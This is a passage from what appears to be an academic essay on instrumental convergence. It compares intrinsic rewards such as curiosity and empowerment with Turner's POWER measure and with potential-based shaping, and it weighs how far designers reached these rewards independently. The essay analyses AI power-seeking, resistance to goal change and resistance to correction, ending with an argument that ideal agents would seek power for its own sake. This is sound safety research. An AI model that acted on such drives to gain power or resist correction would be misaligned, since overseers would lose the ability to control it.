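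A similar method called DIAYN produced agents that could run, walk, hop and do flips. Walking is more useful than flipping for most purposes, but the reward depends only on how well the model can tell the skills apart. Empowerment on the grid also does not measure how useful a cell is. If a prize is in a dead end, an agent that maximises one-step empowerment will still prefer an open cell with nothing in it. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent will not seek a desired state unless that state also has high empowerment.

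Empowerment also depends on what the agent can perceive. In one experiment, the grid contained a box that the agent could push. The agent's empowerment was higher near the box when it could perceive the box, but the same everywhere when it couldn't, even though its actions had the same effects in both cases. An agent that wanted the box in a corner would have had a reason to stay near it whether or not it could perceive it.

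Empowerment rewards acquiring resources only up to a limit. Money tends to increase empowerment, but empowerment can never exceed the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can tell apart. An agent that could reach every cell of the 10 by 10 maze from wherever it stood would always have an empowerment of log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, so it would have no reason to prefer one cell to another. More resources wouldn't help unless it could perceive a new kind of result. Bostrom's agent calculating the digits of pi has no such limit, because more matter and energy would always let it calculate more digits.

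Empowerment matches self-preservation better. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, so an agent that maximises empowerment will tend to avoid dying. Mantiuk and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. When they rewarded the simpler kind for empowerment alone in the lava grid world, it never died, but it also never left its starting state. An agent with a goal to achieve would have had to take some risks. When the researchers rewarded the agent for the sum of information gain and empowerment, it explored most of the grid and discovered more states per death.

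### Empowerment and POWER

Turner's measure, POWER, is the obvious alternative to empowerment, because it is about how well an agent could achieve its goals. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V(s) − R(s)]

The reward function R assigns a reward to every state, and R(s) is the reward for the agent's current state, s. V(s) is the highest return the agent could get under R, starting from s with the discount factor γ. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step, so the result doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

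POWER and empowerment often agree. Suppose rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2 and an empowerment of zero. If the agent can instead choose between two states and stay in the better one, its POWER is 2/3 and its empowerment is 1 bit.

They give different results for the two rooms and two gardens, an example based on one in Turner's thesis. The agent's empowerment is 1 bit over either one step or two, whether or not it can choose its garden separately from its room. But suppose it values the left room and the right garden at 1 each, and everything else at 0. It can get a total of 2 if it can choose separately, but only 1 if each room leads only to the garden on the same side. With random values between 0 and 1, and no discounting, it can expect a total of about 1.33 if it can choose separately and 1.23 if it can't.

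Turner suggests one could repair empowerment by measuring how much the agent's actions reveal about its whole route, instead of only the final state. The first version has two possible routes and the second has four, so this would give 1 bit and 2 bits respectively.

He also objects that the number of steps is an arbitrary choice. Suppose an agent has to alternate between a hallway and either of two rooms. Starting from the hallway, it could be in either room after any odd number of steps, so its empowerment is 1 bit. After any even number, it is always back in the hallway, so its empowerment is 0. Its empowerment therefore never converges as the number of steps increases, whereas its POWER approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

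One-step empowerment and POWER also give different results for the dead end on the grid. Suppose it opens directly onto an open cell. When the agent steps out, its one-step empowerment rises from 1 bit to about 2.3. But Turner proves that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, their POWER can differ by at most 1 − γ when rewards are between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A patient agent has little reason to avoid a dead end it can easily leave, but one-step empowerment doesn't distinguish this from a permanent loss of options, which the agent does have reason to avoid.

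So POWER is the better measure of what an agent with an unknown goal would want, but it depends on which goals go into the average and how likely each one is. Turner points out that if the only goal is to be in the shutdown state, that state has the most POWER. Empowerment doesn't require choosing goals or their probabilities, but it treats every result the agent can distinguish as equally important.

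POWER is also much harder to use as a reward, because calculating it means finding the best policy for many goals, whereas an agent can calculate its empowerment from what its next few actions would do. Engineers therefore have a practical reason to prefer empowerment, even though POWER is closer to the convergent subgoal.

The rewards and the subgoals therefore have only roughly the same targets. Information gain comes closest, though it rewards the agent for learning whether or not what it learns is useful. Empowerment matches staying alive and keeping options open well, but it matches acquiring resources without limit poorly. Competence rewards match least closely, because the match depends heavily on which skills the designers or the agent choose to measure.

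## How independent the designers were

The second premise of the rediscovery argument is that the designers of intrinsic rewards arrived at rewards for curiosity, competence and control independently. If they mostly took the idea from each other, their agreement is much weaker evidence for instrumental convergence.

### Why copying matters

Suppose a reader thinks there is a one-in-five chance that information and control help with most tasks, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then learns that a designer has found a curiosity reward useful, a result she considers twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. This doubles her odds to 2 to 4, a probability of one in three.

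If four more designers make the same discovery, and none of the five knew of the others, each discovery doubles her odds. Together, the five multiply her odds by 2⁵, or 32, bringing them to 8 to 1. But if the other four copied the first designer's reward, and would have done so whether or not it was useful, all five discoveries multiply her odds by only 2.

| Independent sources | Odds multiply by | Probability, starting from 20% |
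|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 3 | 8 | 67% |
| 4 | 16 | 80% |
| 5 | 32 | 89% |

The doubling is an illustration, since nobody has measured how much one designer's success should count. Many real cases also fall between independent invention and copying. A designer who borrows a reward and tries it on a new task, where it could have failed, adds some evidence that it is useful, but none about how readily people think of it. Designers who have never heard of each other can still share a source, for example if they all value curiosity because they have watched children play. Another designer's agreement is the strongest evidence when it rules out an explanation that the earlier cases left open, such as copying or a shared human taste.

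### From monkeys to the playroom

One line of research behind these rewards began with studies of animals. In the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull held that all motivation came from bodily needs, such as hunger, or from things an animal had learned to associate with meeting those needs. On this theory, a rat would explore only because exploring had led to food or safety in the past.

*Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) recounts experiments that undermined the theory that animals act only to reduce drives such as hunger. Hungry rats sometimes explored an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window. The term "intrinsic motivation" seems to have first appeared in a 1950 paper by the psychologist Harry Harlow, whose rhesus monkeys worked on mechanical puzzles for hours without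 reward.

Psychologists then tried to work out what the animals were seeking. Daniel Berlyne suggested that they preferred moderate amounts of novelty, surprise and complexity. In a 1957 experiment by other researchers, rats could run around either loop of a figure-eight track. One loop had horizontal stripes on its walls, which look much the same as a rat runs past, and the other had vertical stripes, which make the rat's view keep changing. Rats that first preferred the horizontal stripes later spent most of their time with the vertical ones, but few switched the other way. The experimenters concluded that a sight becomes simpler to an animal as the animal gets used to it, and the animal then moves on to something slightly more complex.

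Robert White made the argument that mattered most to engineers. Some of his colleagues had responded to the new findings by adding exploration, manipulation and activity drives to Hull's list. White objected in 1959 that these had little in common with hunger, because they don't correspond to a bodily need and no act satisfies them as eating satisfies hunger. He proposed grouping them as a motive for *competence*, by which he meant dealing effectively with one's surroundings.

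Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, writes that White's view "greatly influenced" him, his colleagues and his students. His paper with Chentanez and Singh on the simulated playroom cites White in its first paragraph. But the three say the most direct inspiration for their experiment was research on dopamine. Brain cells that release dopamine respond to unexpected rewards and to new sights and sounds, but they respond less as the sights and sounds become familiar. The playroom agent's reward for lights and sounds likewise shrank as the agent learned to predict them.

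So the researchers designed the playroom reward by turning findings about animals into a formula. Its success was still informative, because the agent could have failed to learn anything useful. But the researchers were trying to give machines something they already believed was valuable in animals. They also knew about earlier engineering work, and named Schmidhuber's research on curiosity and the use of exploration bonuses as the most similar to their own.

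Much of developmental robotics, which tries to build robots that learn in stages as children do, also has its origins in psychology. For example, one method rewards a robot for staying where learning is challenging but not overwhelming. According to Salge and colleagues, this is an attempt to formalise "flow", the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's name for being absorbed in an activity. Competence rewards in robots are therefore little evidence that designers discovered the idea independently of psychology.

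### Engineers with other starting points

Other designers began with an engineering problem. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, from around 1990, describes agents that learn a model of a maze and use it to plan. If a shorter route opens, the model is out of date, and an agent that always takes the best route it knows will never discover the new one.

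His solution was to add a bonus to the reward for each action:

bonus = ε√n

Here n is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in that position, and ε is a small number the designer chooses. If ε is 0.01, an action the agent hasn't tried for 100 steps gets a bonus of 0.1. After 10,000 steps the bonus is 1, the same as the reward for reaching the goal in his basic maze.

Sutton compared agents with and without the bonus. In one test, he blocked the usual route after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. An agent without the bonus found the new route about as reliably as the one with it, because running into the barrier was enough to reveal the change. In the other test, he left the old route open and added a shortcut after 3,000 steps. Only the agent with the bonus found the shortcut. Until then, it had earned slightly less because it kept checking actions that led nowhere.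 Sutton notes that it would eventually do worse in a maze that never changed.

None of this reasoning depends on the psychology of curiosity, and Sutton mostly cites work on planning, learning and control. His bonus is more similar to those in the mathematics of *bandit problems*, where a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. A common solution is to add a bonus to each machine's average payout so far and play the machine with the highest total. One version of the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is total plays and n is plays on that machine. After 100 plays, a machine the gambler has tried 50 times gets a bonus of about 0.43, and one he has tried twice gets about 2.1.

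The gambler wants money and doesn't need to like novelty. The bonus corrects for how little two plays reveal about what a machine pays. Dayan and Sejnowski later justified Sutton's kind of bonus in a similar way in *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*. They started from the problem of balancing exploration against reward, which is generally too hard to solve exactly, and derived bonuses from an approximation that control theorists had published in 1965. This makes shared taste a less likely explanation, because a designer who didn't care for curiosity could follow the same derivation.

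The independence of Jürgen Schmidhuber's work is harder to judge. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), he wanted a better way to train a model of the world. Earlier systems often collected their training data by acting at random, so they wasted time on things they already predicted well and on things they could never learn to predict. He first rewarded the agent whenever its model made a mistake, but this attracted it to anything random. He then rewarded it when the model's predictions became more reliable. In a world of 100 states that was partly random and partly predictable, the model's error fell up to ten times faster than with random search.

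Schmidhuber seems to have reached his theory, which favours things that are neither fully familiar nor hopelessly confusing, by fixing a fault in his earlier reward. All sixteen references in his 1991 paper, seven of them to his own work, concern neural networks, control or reinforcement learning. Barto describes a later version of the theory as a modern descendant of the psychologists' idea that animals prefer moderate complexity, but the similarity doesn't show that one came from the other.

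Still, Schmidhuber called the agent's behaviour "curiosity" and "boredom", which he could have known from experience without reading Berlyne. He also knew about Sutton's work and presented his method as an improvement on the way Sutton's system chose what to try next. Schmidhuber (2010) later dated his first version, a reward for prediction error, to 1990, about the same time as Sutton's bonus. That version could therefore have been an independent discovery, although the second was not entirely independent.

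The two researchers also both used Q-learning, a method Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989 for estimating how much reward each action will eventually bring. A designer who uses such a method and wants an agent to explore will naturally think of rewarding it for exploring. The shared method explains why both built a reward, so only their choice of what to reward is evidence for the third premise.

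### Where empowerment came from

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 without borrowing psychology's theory of intrinsic motivation. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* cites information theory, work on control and James Gibson, a psychologist of perception who argued that animals perceive their surroundings in terms of what they can do there. It doesn't cite Harlow, White, Berlyne or Schmidhuber.

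The designers of empowerment developed new mathematics for the old belief that control is worth having. They started from familiar examples of control being useful, such as status and money. The idea was also much older in psychology. In 1901, Karl Groos explained play partly by an impulse to extend one's power over nearby objects.

One of their examples, the board game Othello, is better evidence than the rest. Players try to finish with the most pieces. According to the companion paper on empowerment, strategy improved greatly when players discovered the value of *mobility*, the number of moves available to them. They found that keeping their options open helped them achieve the goal they already had, without anyone rewarding them for mobility. This is closer to what instrumental convergence predicts than an agent that seeks control because its designer rewards it, though it is only one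 game.

By 2013 these lines of research were no longer separate. Salge and colleagues discuss Schmidhuber's curiosity and the playroom research, and describe empowerment as a complement to them. They point out that an agent can have plenty of empowerment while knowing little about its surroundings. An agent that seeks only empowerment would then have no reason to learn more, but a curious one would. Papers that draw on all of this work can still test the rewards on new tasks, but they are not independent discoveries of the idea.

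### Counting the separate lines

On a generous count, four independent lines of work remain: the psychology of motivation, the study of exploration under uncertainty, Schmidhuber's work on learning models, and empowerment. Schmidhuber was building on Sutton's work, so his could also be counted as part of the second line, which would leave three.

The lines did not all lead to the same reward, so multiplying the reader's odds by 8 or 16 would still be a mistake. Sutton and Schmidhuber rewarded agents for gaining information, Klyubin and his colleagues rewarded control, and only the psychologists and those who followed them were interested in both. So two or three separate lines led to information, and two led to control. If each line doubles the odds, they increase by a factor of 4 or 8 for information and 4 for control.

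The designers also disagree about whether prediction or control matters more. Barto thinks prediction is useful only because it helps with control. People can't control the weather, but they can use a forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella. He says Schmidhuber would instead treat control as a result of trying to predict better. Someone who thinks information and control are both useful needn't settle this disagreement, but it makes it harder to say that the designers all discovered the same thing.

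### Evolution as another discoverer

Evolution produced curious animals long before anyone designed a reward for curiosity. Its results weren't shaped by a theory about what would be useful or by an incentive to publish, so two of the worries about human designers don't apply to it.

There is also good evidence that evolution, and not just each animal's own experience, makes exploration rewarding. Babies begin exploring soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that it leads to food or comfort. Animals also keep exploring when it brings neither, whereas a liking learned by association would fade. Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg (2010) conclude that evolution probably made exploration and play rewarding because they helped animals reproduce.

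Evolution and the psychological line have to count as one source, so adding evolution to the list doesn't simply add another doubling. Harlow and White were studying evolution's results, Barto's group was imitating them, and the empowerment researchers took some of their examples from animals. Rats, monkeys and people also share ancestors, so their curiosity may have evolved only once. Finding curiosity in very distantly related animals would be stronger evidence.

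On this stricter count, information has two sources, evolution and the engineers who worked on uncertainty. Control also has about two, evolution and the Othello players. If each source again doubles the odds, the reader's probability rises from 20% to 50% for both information and control. This probably gives evolution too little weight, because natural selection has acted on curiosity in a far wider range of conditions than a maze with a few dozen cells provides.

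However, evolution also provides limited evidence for instrumental convergence. Animals have to find food, escape predators and attract mates, but natural selection favours all of these for the same reason: they lead to more descendants. Animals' curiosity is evidence that information helps with many tasks that serve reproduction, but it is weaker evidence that information would help an agent with an unrelated goal.

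Barto adds that evolution can make something rewarding only if it stays useful over many generations. A fixed sign of food may become attractive in itself, but a particular place won't unless food is found there generation after generation. He infers that the best reward depends on the tasks an agent will face, and he doubts that any single principle explains all intrinsic motivation. Evolution can also reduce an animal's access to information. Salge and colleagues mention fish that live in permanent darkness, where highly developed eyes are a burden with no benefit.

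Computer programs that search for good rewards could be less biased toward curiosity than their designers, but people still choose the tasks and which rewards the programs can test.

### What the published successes leave out

Even completely independent designers can mislead readers if they report only their successes. Suppose a curiosity reward helps on 60% of tasks if the usefulness claim is true and on 30% if it is false. A success on a single task that the designer chose in advance is then twice as likely if the claim is true, which is the doubling in the earlier example.

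Now suppose the designer tries five tasks and reports only those where the reward helps. She will have something to publish about 99% of the time if the claim is true and about 83% of the time if it is false, so her paper multiplies the reader's odds that the claim is true by only 1.2. Five such papers by independent designers would multiply those odds by about 2.4 instead of 32.

Nobody knows how many failed rewards have gone unpublished, so we can't tell how large this effect is, and a count of papers reporting successes is not very informative. The early papers weren't all one-sided, since Sutton reported that his bonus had a drawback.

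Designers have also had reasons to reward the opposite of curiosity. Salge and colleagues describe a method called *homeokinesis*, in which an agent acts so that its model can predict what happens next. Such methods tend to lead an agent into stable, predictable surroundings, so their designers have to add something to keep its behaviour varied.

The simplest reward for *minimising surprise* is the count bonus with its sign reversed:

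reward(s) = log₂ [N(s) / N]

N(s) is again the number of visits to state s, and N is the total number of visits, so the agent now loses most by entering states it has rarely visited.

Rewarding an agent for avoiding surprise can be sensible. A robot trying to stand on the deck of a ship in a storm will end up in many unfamiliar positions if it falls over, so avoiding surprise would help it stay upright. In a quiet maze with a distant prize, the same reward would keep it near the entrance. Whether it works better to reward surprise or penalize it depends on whether the main danger is missing something or losing what the agent already has. If designers mostly test their agents in quiet mazes, they will find curiosity useful more often than they would in conditions like the ship's.

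A defender of the rediscovery argument could reply that both agents seek control, one by learning about its surroundings and the other by keeping them stable. That may be right, but it makes control the convergent subgoal and curiosity only one way of getting it. It also makes the argument harder to test, because if rewards for seeking surprise and rewards for avoiding it both count as support, the success of either is weaker evidence.

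Designers do not always reward control either. Turner developed a method called attainable utility preservation, which rewards an agent for doing its task but penalises it for changing how well it could do various other tasks. If an action would raise its expected score on another task from 0.6 to 0.9, the penalty is the same as for a loss of 0.3. This is not evidence against the usefulness of control, because Turner added the penalty to stop agents from causing side effects and acquiring power, which he expects many of them to have reason to do. It does show that designers decide what to reward according to what they want from an agent, and sometimes they want it to have less control.

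The list of matches is also selective. Curiosity rewards clearly resemble the search for information, but it is easy to overlook the convergent subgoals that have no common engineered counterpart. For example, there is no widely used reward for protecting one's own goals from change. Self-preservation does have a counterpart, because designers often reward robots for keeping variables such as fuel or temperature within safe limits, but they took that idea from Hull, so it isn't an independent discovery either.

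This gap needn't count against instrumental convergence. Barto points out that in a standard learning system, the source of the reward lies outside the part that learns, so that part can't fully control it. An agent that has no way to change its reward gains nothing from learning to protect it, and its designer has no reason to encourage such learning. The designer may also want to correct the reward later, and an agent that tried to preserve it would get in the way.

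## Subgoals a planner derives and terms a designer adds

Designers give curiosity bonuses to agents that would not otherwise explore. An agent that planned well enough would explore without a bonus whenever it expected to gain more task reward from what it learned than it would lose by exploring. The third premise of the rediscovery argument is that designers keep arriving at these rewards because information, competence and control help with most tasks. How far the success of these rewards supports that premise depends on how the bonus relates to the planner's reasoning.

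### Planning to learn

In an ordinary decision process, a state describes the agent's situation. In a *Bayes-adaptive decision process*, an idea that dates from 1959, a state also includes what the agent knows. Each state is a pair (s, h), where s is the situation and h is the history of everything the agent has seen, done and earned. The agent begins with a probability for each world M it might be in and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

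p(M | h) ∝ p(h | M) × p(M)

It then gives each state the value

V(s, h) = the maximum over actions a of [expected reward + γ × expected V(s′, h′)]

Both expectations use p(M | h), and h′ is the history after the agent has seen the result of its action. Because h′ includes that result, the agent can evaluate a plan such as "try the bush, and come back if it is empty".

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) illustrates this with a caterpillar. It hatches on a weed, where eating gives a reward of 21 per step. A nearby bush has a 10% chance of being a better food source, worth 150 per step, and is otherwise worth nothing. Moving between the plants in either direction gives a reward of −5, and the caterpillar can find out what the bush is worth only by eating there.

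Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.95. Eating at the weed forever is worth 21 ÷ (1 − 0.95), or 420. The value of inspecting the bush takes a few more steps to calculate:

- If the bush is good, the caterpillar stays there, which is worth 150 ÷ 0.05 = 3,000 from its first bite.
- If the bush is empty, it gets 0 for the first bite, pays 5 to walk back and then eats at the weed forever. This is worth 0 − 5γ + 420γ², or about 374.
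- The average, with weights of 10% and 90%, is about 637.
- The caterpillar must first pay 5 to get there, and everything else comes one step later, so inspecting is worth −5 + 0.95 × 637, or about 600.

The caterpillar should therefore inspect the bush, even though the bush is probably empty and the caterpillar gets no reward for novelty. If it finds nothing the first time, it goes back to the weed and stays there.

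The same formulas give different answers for other discount factors. The last column of the table shows how well the caterpillar could expect to do if it knew from the start whether the bush was good.

| Discount factor | Stay at the weed | Inspect the bush | Know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42 | 13.6 | 52.3 |
| 0.8 | 105 | 100.5 | 154 |
| 0.9 | 210 | 264.1 | 323.5 |
| 0.95 | 420 | 600 | 662.5 |

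Inspecting becomes the better choice when the discount factor is above about 0.815. At 0.8, knowing about the bush would raise the caterpillar's expected return by 49, but the walking, delay and wasted bite needed to find out would lower it by 53.5, so it shouldn't inspect. One time in ten, it will then spend its life next to a bush worth seven times as much as its weed. Lidayan and colleagues note that even an optimal learner doesn't always explore enough to find the best policy.

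The caterpillar's best choice also depends on how likely the bush is to be good. With a discount factor of 0.95, it should stay where it is if that chance is below about 2.8%.

### Why ordinary learners need help

Many common learning algorithms don't plan this way. Lidayan and colleagues model them as choosing the policy with the highest expected return under their current beliefs, as if those beliefs would never change. With γ at 0.95, a caterpillar that chooses this way compares the expected returns of three fixed plans: 420 for eating at the weed forever, 280 for going to the bush and staying there whatever happens, and −100 for walking back and forth. It chooses the weed and never learns about the bush.

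Its estimate for the bush is 320 too low because it leaves out the possibility of returning if the bush is empty. A reward for trying something new could make up the difference.

Planning that accounts for what the agent will learn is often impractical. If an agent has two actions at each step, each with two possible results, there are over a million possible histories after ten steps and about a trillion after twenty. An agent that can't search them all may do better with a simple reward bonus than with a poor approximation of the full calculation.

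### Information and opportunity

Lidayan and colleagues divide the value of a state into two parts. The *value of opportunity* is what the agent could expect from its situation if it had learned nothing since the start. The *value of information* is the difference that its history makes:

value of opportunity = V(s, h₀)

value of information = V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)

Here h₀ is the history before the agent has learned anything, and the two parts add up to V(s, h). Watching a random television screen lengthens the history without adding value, but exploring an empty part of a maze can add value because it leaves less of the maze to search.

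On this definition, a particular discovery can have a negative value. If the caterpillar learns while still at the weed that the bush is empty, its expected return falls from 600 to 420, so the information has a value of −180. Learning that the bush is good has a value of 2,245. The probability-weighted average is 62.5, which is the most expected return the caterpillar should give up to find out, before it knows the answer. A planner needs only this average to decide whether finding out justifies the return it would give up.

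Control can be valuable to a planner for similar reasons. At the fork with one end state on the left and three on the right, the agent could expect to do better on the right because it knew what each state was worth. A planner that doesn't know this yet gains from the extra options only if it will learn something about them before choosing, and otherwise it can expect the same on either side.

Many learners misjudge one or both parts of a state's value. Lidayan and colleagues classify intrinsic rewards and shaping terms by the error that each could correct:

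| The learner's error | Rewards that could correct it |
|---|---|
| It undervalues information | Prediction error, count bonuses, information gain, learning distinguishable skills, rewards for varied actions |
| It undervalues some situations | Getting closer to a goal, reaching a subgoal, keeping possession of a ball |
| It overvalues some situations | Avoiding surprise, a cost for using information, a penalty for bending a robot's joints too far |
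| It undervalues information and overvalues some situations | Empowerment, "information capture" (reducing uncertainty while keeping the surroundings stable) |
| It undervalues both information and some situations | Bonuses for actions that might turn out well, rewards for completing a necessary subtask for the first time |

The classification depends on the environment as well as the reward. A penalty for surprise could keep a driverless taxi away from erratic drivers, but it could also make the taxi avoid Times Square because the advertisements are hard to predict.

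The place of empowerment in the table is surprising, since most people think of it as a reward for control. Lidayan and colleagues split the mutual information between an agent's action and the next state into two terms:

I(s′; a | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | s, s′)

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is large when the agent's actions are varied, which they interpret as encouraging it to explore. The second reduces the total when the result of an action doesn't reveal which action the agent took, as happens when a predator has caught it. This helps explain why agents rewarded for empowerment in an earlier experiment escaped predators or flowing lava, even when that meant hiding in a tiny corner.

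Empowerment may be better evidence that avoiding helpless situations is useful than that gathering information is. An agent can have high empowerment without trying anything new, and if it already knows what all its actions do, varying them teaches it nothing.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

A bonus may help an agent learn but still leave it with the wrong policy. Klassen (2016) gives a simple example in the teaching slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A bicycle moves along a row of four positions. It loses 1 for each move between positions and gets 100 for moving from the last position to the goal. Without discounting, the direct route from the first position earns 100 − 3 = 97.

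The designer now adds 3 for each move towards the last position, to encourage progress. The direct route is worth 106, but a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the pair earns 1. The bicycle can always earn more by making another such trip, so it has no reason to finish. This happened in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal without penalising it for driving away. It went round in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

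Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that avoids this problem. In *potential-based shaping*, the designer gives every state s a number φ(s), called its potential, and adds this amount to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

If the four bicycle positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward earns a bonus of 3 and a step back loses 3, so a round trip is worth −2, as it was before the designer added anything. If the goal also has a potential of 9, every route from the first position to the goal earns 9 more than before, so the best route stays the same.

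The general proof adds up the bonuses along a whole route, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γφ(s₁) and the second contributes −γφ(s₁), so they cancel. The γ²φ(s₂) terms cancel in the same way, and so on along the route. After n steps, only γⁿφ(sₙ) − φ(s₀) is left. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first of these terms shrinks to zero as n grows, leaving

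total bonus = −φ(s₀)

This total depends only on where the agent starts, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount. The best policy therefore remains the best, and nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal.

For example, suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 moves from a state with a potential of 0 to one with a potential of 10 and stays there. The move earns a bonus of 9.5, and each later step earns 0.95 × 10 − 10, or −0.5. These later losses have a discounted total of −9.5, which cancels the bonus, so the bonus encourages the agent to go there without giving it a lasting reason to stay.

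Ng and colleagues also showed that, without knowing more about the environment, a designer can't be sure that any other kind of bonus will leave the best policy unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by identifying every change to a reward that preserves the best policies in a given task.

The ideal potential is the value of each state to an agent that plans perfectly. In the caterpillar example, with γ at 0.95, the value is about 600 at the weed and 637 at the bush before the caterpillar has tasted anything. If these are the potentials, going to the bush earns −5 plus a bonus of 5, a total of 0. Staying at the weed for a step earns 21 plus a bonus of −30, a total of −9. A caterpillar that looked only one step ahead would now go to the bush, because the bonus reflects planning that the caterpillar doesn't do itself.

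But the designer has to do most of that calculation first. Aubret and colleagues described the same difficulty for navigation. In practice, designers use a rough estimate. In one example Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid to a goal in the opposite corner. It loses 1 unit of reward per step, and each move goes as intended with probability 0.8. The designers divided the remaining distance by 0.8 and used the negative of the result as the potential.

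### When the bonus depends on what the agent has learned

The potentials of Ng and colleagues depend only on the agent's current situation, so they can't reward the agent for what it knows. Lidayan and colleagues make the potential a function of the agent's whole history, such as the number of different places it has visited or how certain it is about how its world works. They prove that a bonus based on such a potential leaves the best way of *learning* unchanged, because the terms cancel as before.

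So a curiosity bonus of this form would make no difference to a perfect Bayes-adaptive planner, which already takes the value of information into account when deciding how much to explore. The bonus can help only an agent that plans without accounting for that value.

Lidayan and colleagues tested this on a system that learns how to learn. It faced many pairs of slot machines, with ten pulls per pair. One machine in each pair paid out 90% of the time and the other 10%. Early in training, the system tried both machines more than it should have. It learned a good strategy even without a bonus, but learned one faster with a bonus whose potential was the number of times it had pulled whichever machine paid out first.

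When the researchers used the number of pulls directly as a reward, the system learned to stick with the first machine that paid, even if it was the bad one. The useful correction here was a reward for exploring less. A designer who assumed that a struggling learner always needs more curiosity would have made the problem worse.

When the goal is to find the best policy for one environment, rather than the best way to learn, a potential that depends on history can change which policy is best, because the potential may keep going up and down. Lidayan and colleagues prove that this effect eventually becomes negligible if the potential can only rise and has an upper limit. The number of different levers an agent has tried meets both conditions.

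In one experiment, an agent had 100 levers, one of which paid 10 per pull. When its potential was the number of different levers it had tried, it tried more of them than an agent without a bonus did, then settled on the best one. A reward for varied pulls did not fade in this way, and the agent kept switching levers. That reward was ten times the entropy of the last ten pulls, or about 23 (using natural logarithms) if all ten levers were different, so the agent could get more by varying its choices than by pulling the best lever every time.

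Prediction error can have the same effect. In another test, an agent could walk along eight positions to a reward at the far end or stop near the start and watch a random television. With a large enough curiosity bonus, it learned to watch television and earned almost no task reward. The researchers then replaced the bonus with two potentials, one for unfamiliar positions and one for the best accuracy the agent's model had reached so far. With these, the agent found the reward faster than with no bonus and kept collecting it.

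But a bonus that doesn't change the best policy may not help the car learn. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car has to build up speed by rolling back and forth in a valley before it can reach a flag on the hill. Rewarding the car for its distance from the bottom taught it to avoid the flag and keep collecting bonuses. Using this distance as an ordinary potential removed that incentive but didn't speed up learning, possibly because the car lost its bonus each time it rolled back. A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far worked better. It rewarded the car for getting higher than before and didn't penalise it for the backward rolls it needed.

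Many rewards designers have used for curiosity, competence and control are not in potential form. Sutton's bonus for long-untried actions, for example, never disappears. But a planner in a maze that might change would also have a reason to keep checking, so whether a lasting bonus distorts the agent's behaviour depends on how much there is still to learn.

### What a successful bonus is evidence for

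If a curiosity bonus helps because the learner undervalues information, its success supports the usefulness claim. In that case, the bonus speeds up learning by leading the learner to information worth having. To that extent, the sample-efficiency reply is compatible with instrumental convergence.

A capable agent may explore without having, or needing, a separate drive for curiosity. The caterpillar goes to the bush for food, so it would have no reason to go if it knew the bush was empty. A reward for novelty could still send it there. In a good design, the novelty bonus stands in for a term that a better planner would calculate from the task reward.

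This supports a modest form of the third premise. Designers may keep adding similar bonuses partly because information and control help on many tasks, and partly because their learning algorithms share similar flaws. Standard algorithms that don't account for their own future learning, for example, will undervalue information on many tasks. A bonus's success depends on both the task and the learner, so counting successes doesn't show how much each contributed.

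Changing the learner while keeping the task the same would help separate them. If a short-sighted agent needed a bonus to inspect the bush and a far-sighted one inspected it without a bonus, that would be good evidence that the information was useful and the bonus only compensated for poor planning. Experiments on planners with limited foresight allow this kind of comparison. An agent that had learned to explore without a bonus would be even more relevant to the pursuit claim.

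A planner's failure to explore would not always be evidence against instrumental convergence. The caterpillar with a discount factor of 0.8, for example, could use the information but has a better option. The thesis is plausible for information in general, but it doesn't imply that an agent will seek information no matter how much reward it must give up.

### Is a drive for empowerment built in?

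Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that the most capable agents would seek control for its own sake as well as for what it helps them achieve. If they are right, a control reward would be more than a substitute for good planning, because even a perfect planner would have the same drive.

Their argument is about AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives each a probability, and takes the action with the highest expected return. No computer could do the full calculation. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023) proposed a variant, Self-AIXI, that replaces much of the planning with predictions of its own future actions. It chooses the action that looks best assuming its later actions match those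 predictions. They prove that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI.

Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to Self-AIXI that depends on the difference between the best policy, π*, and the agent's prediction of its own behaviour, ζ. They then relate this difference to an approximate measure of empowerment:

variational empowerment = mutual information − the sum of KL(π* ‖ ζ) over the next few steps

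As the agent learns, ζ approaches π* and the KL terms approach zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that variational empowerment then reaches its maximum, so an ideal agent also maximises empowerment. They infer that such an agent would seek power intrinsically.

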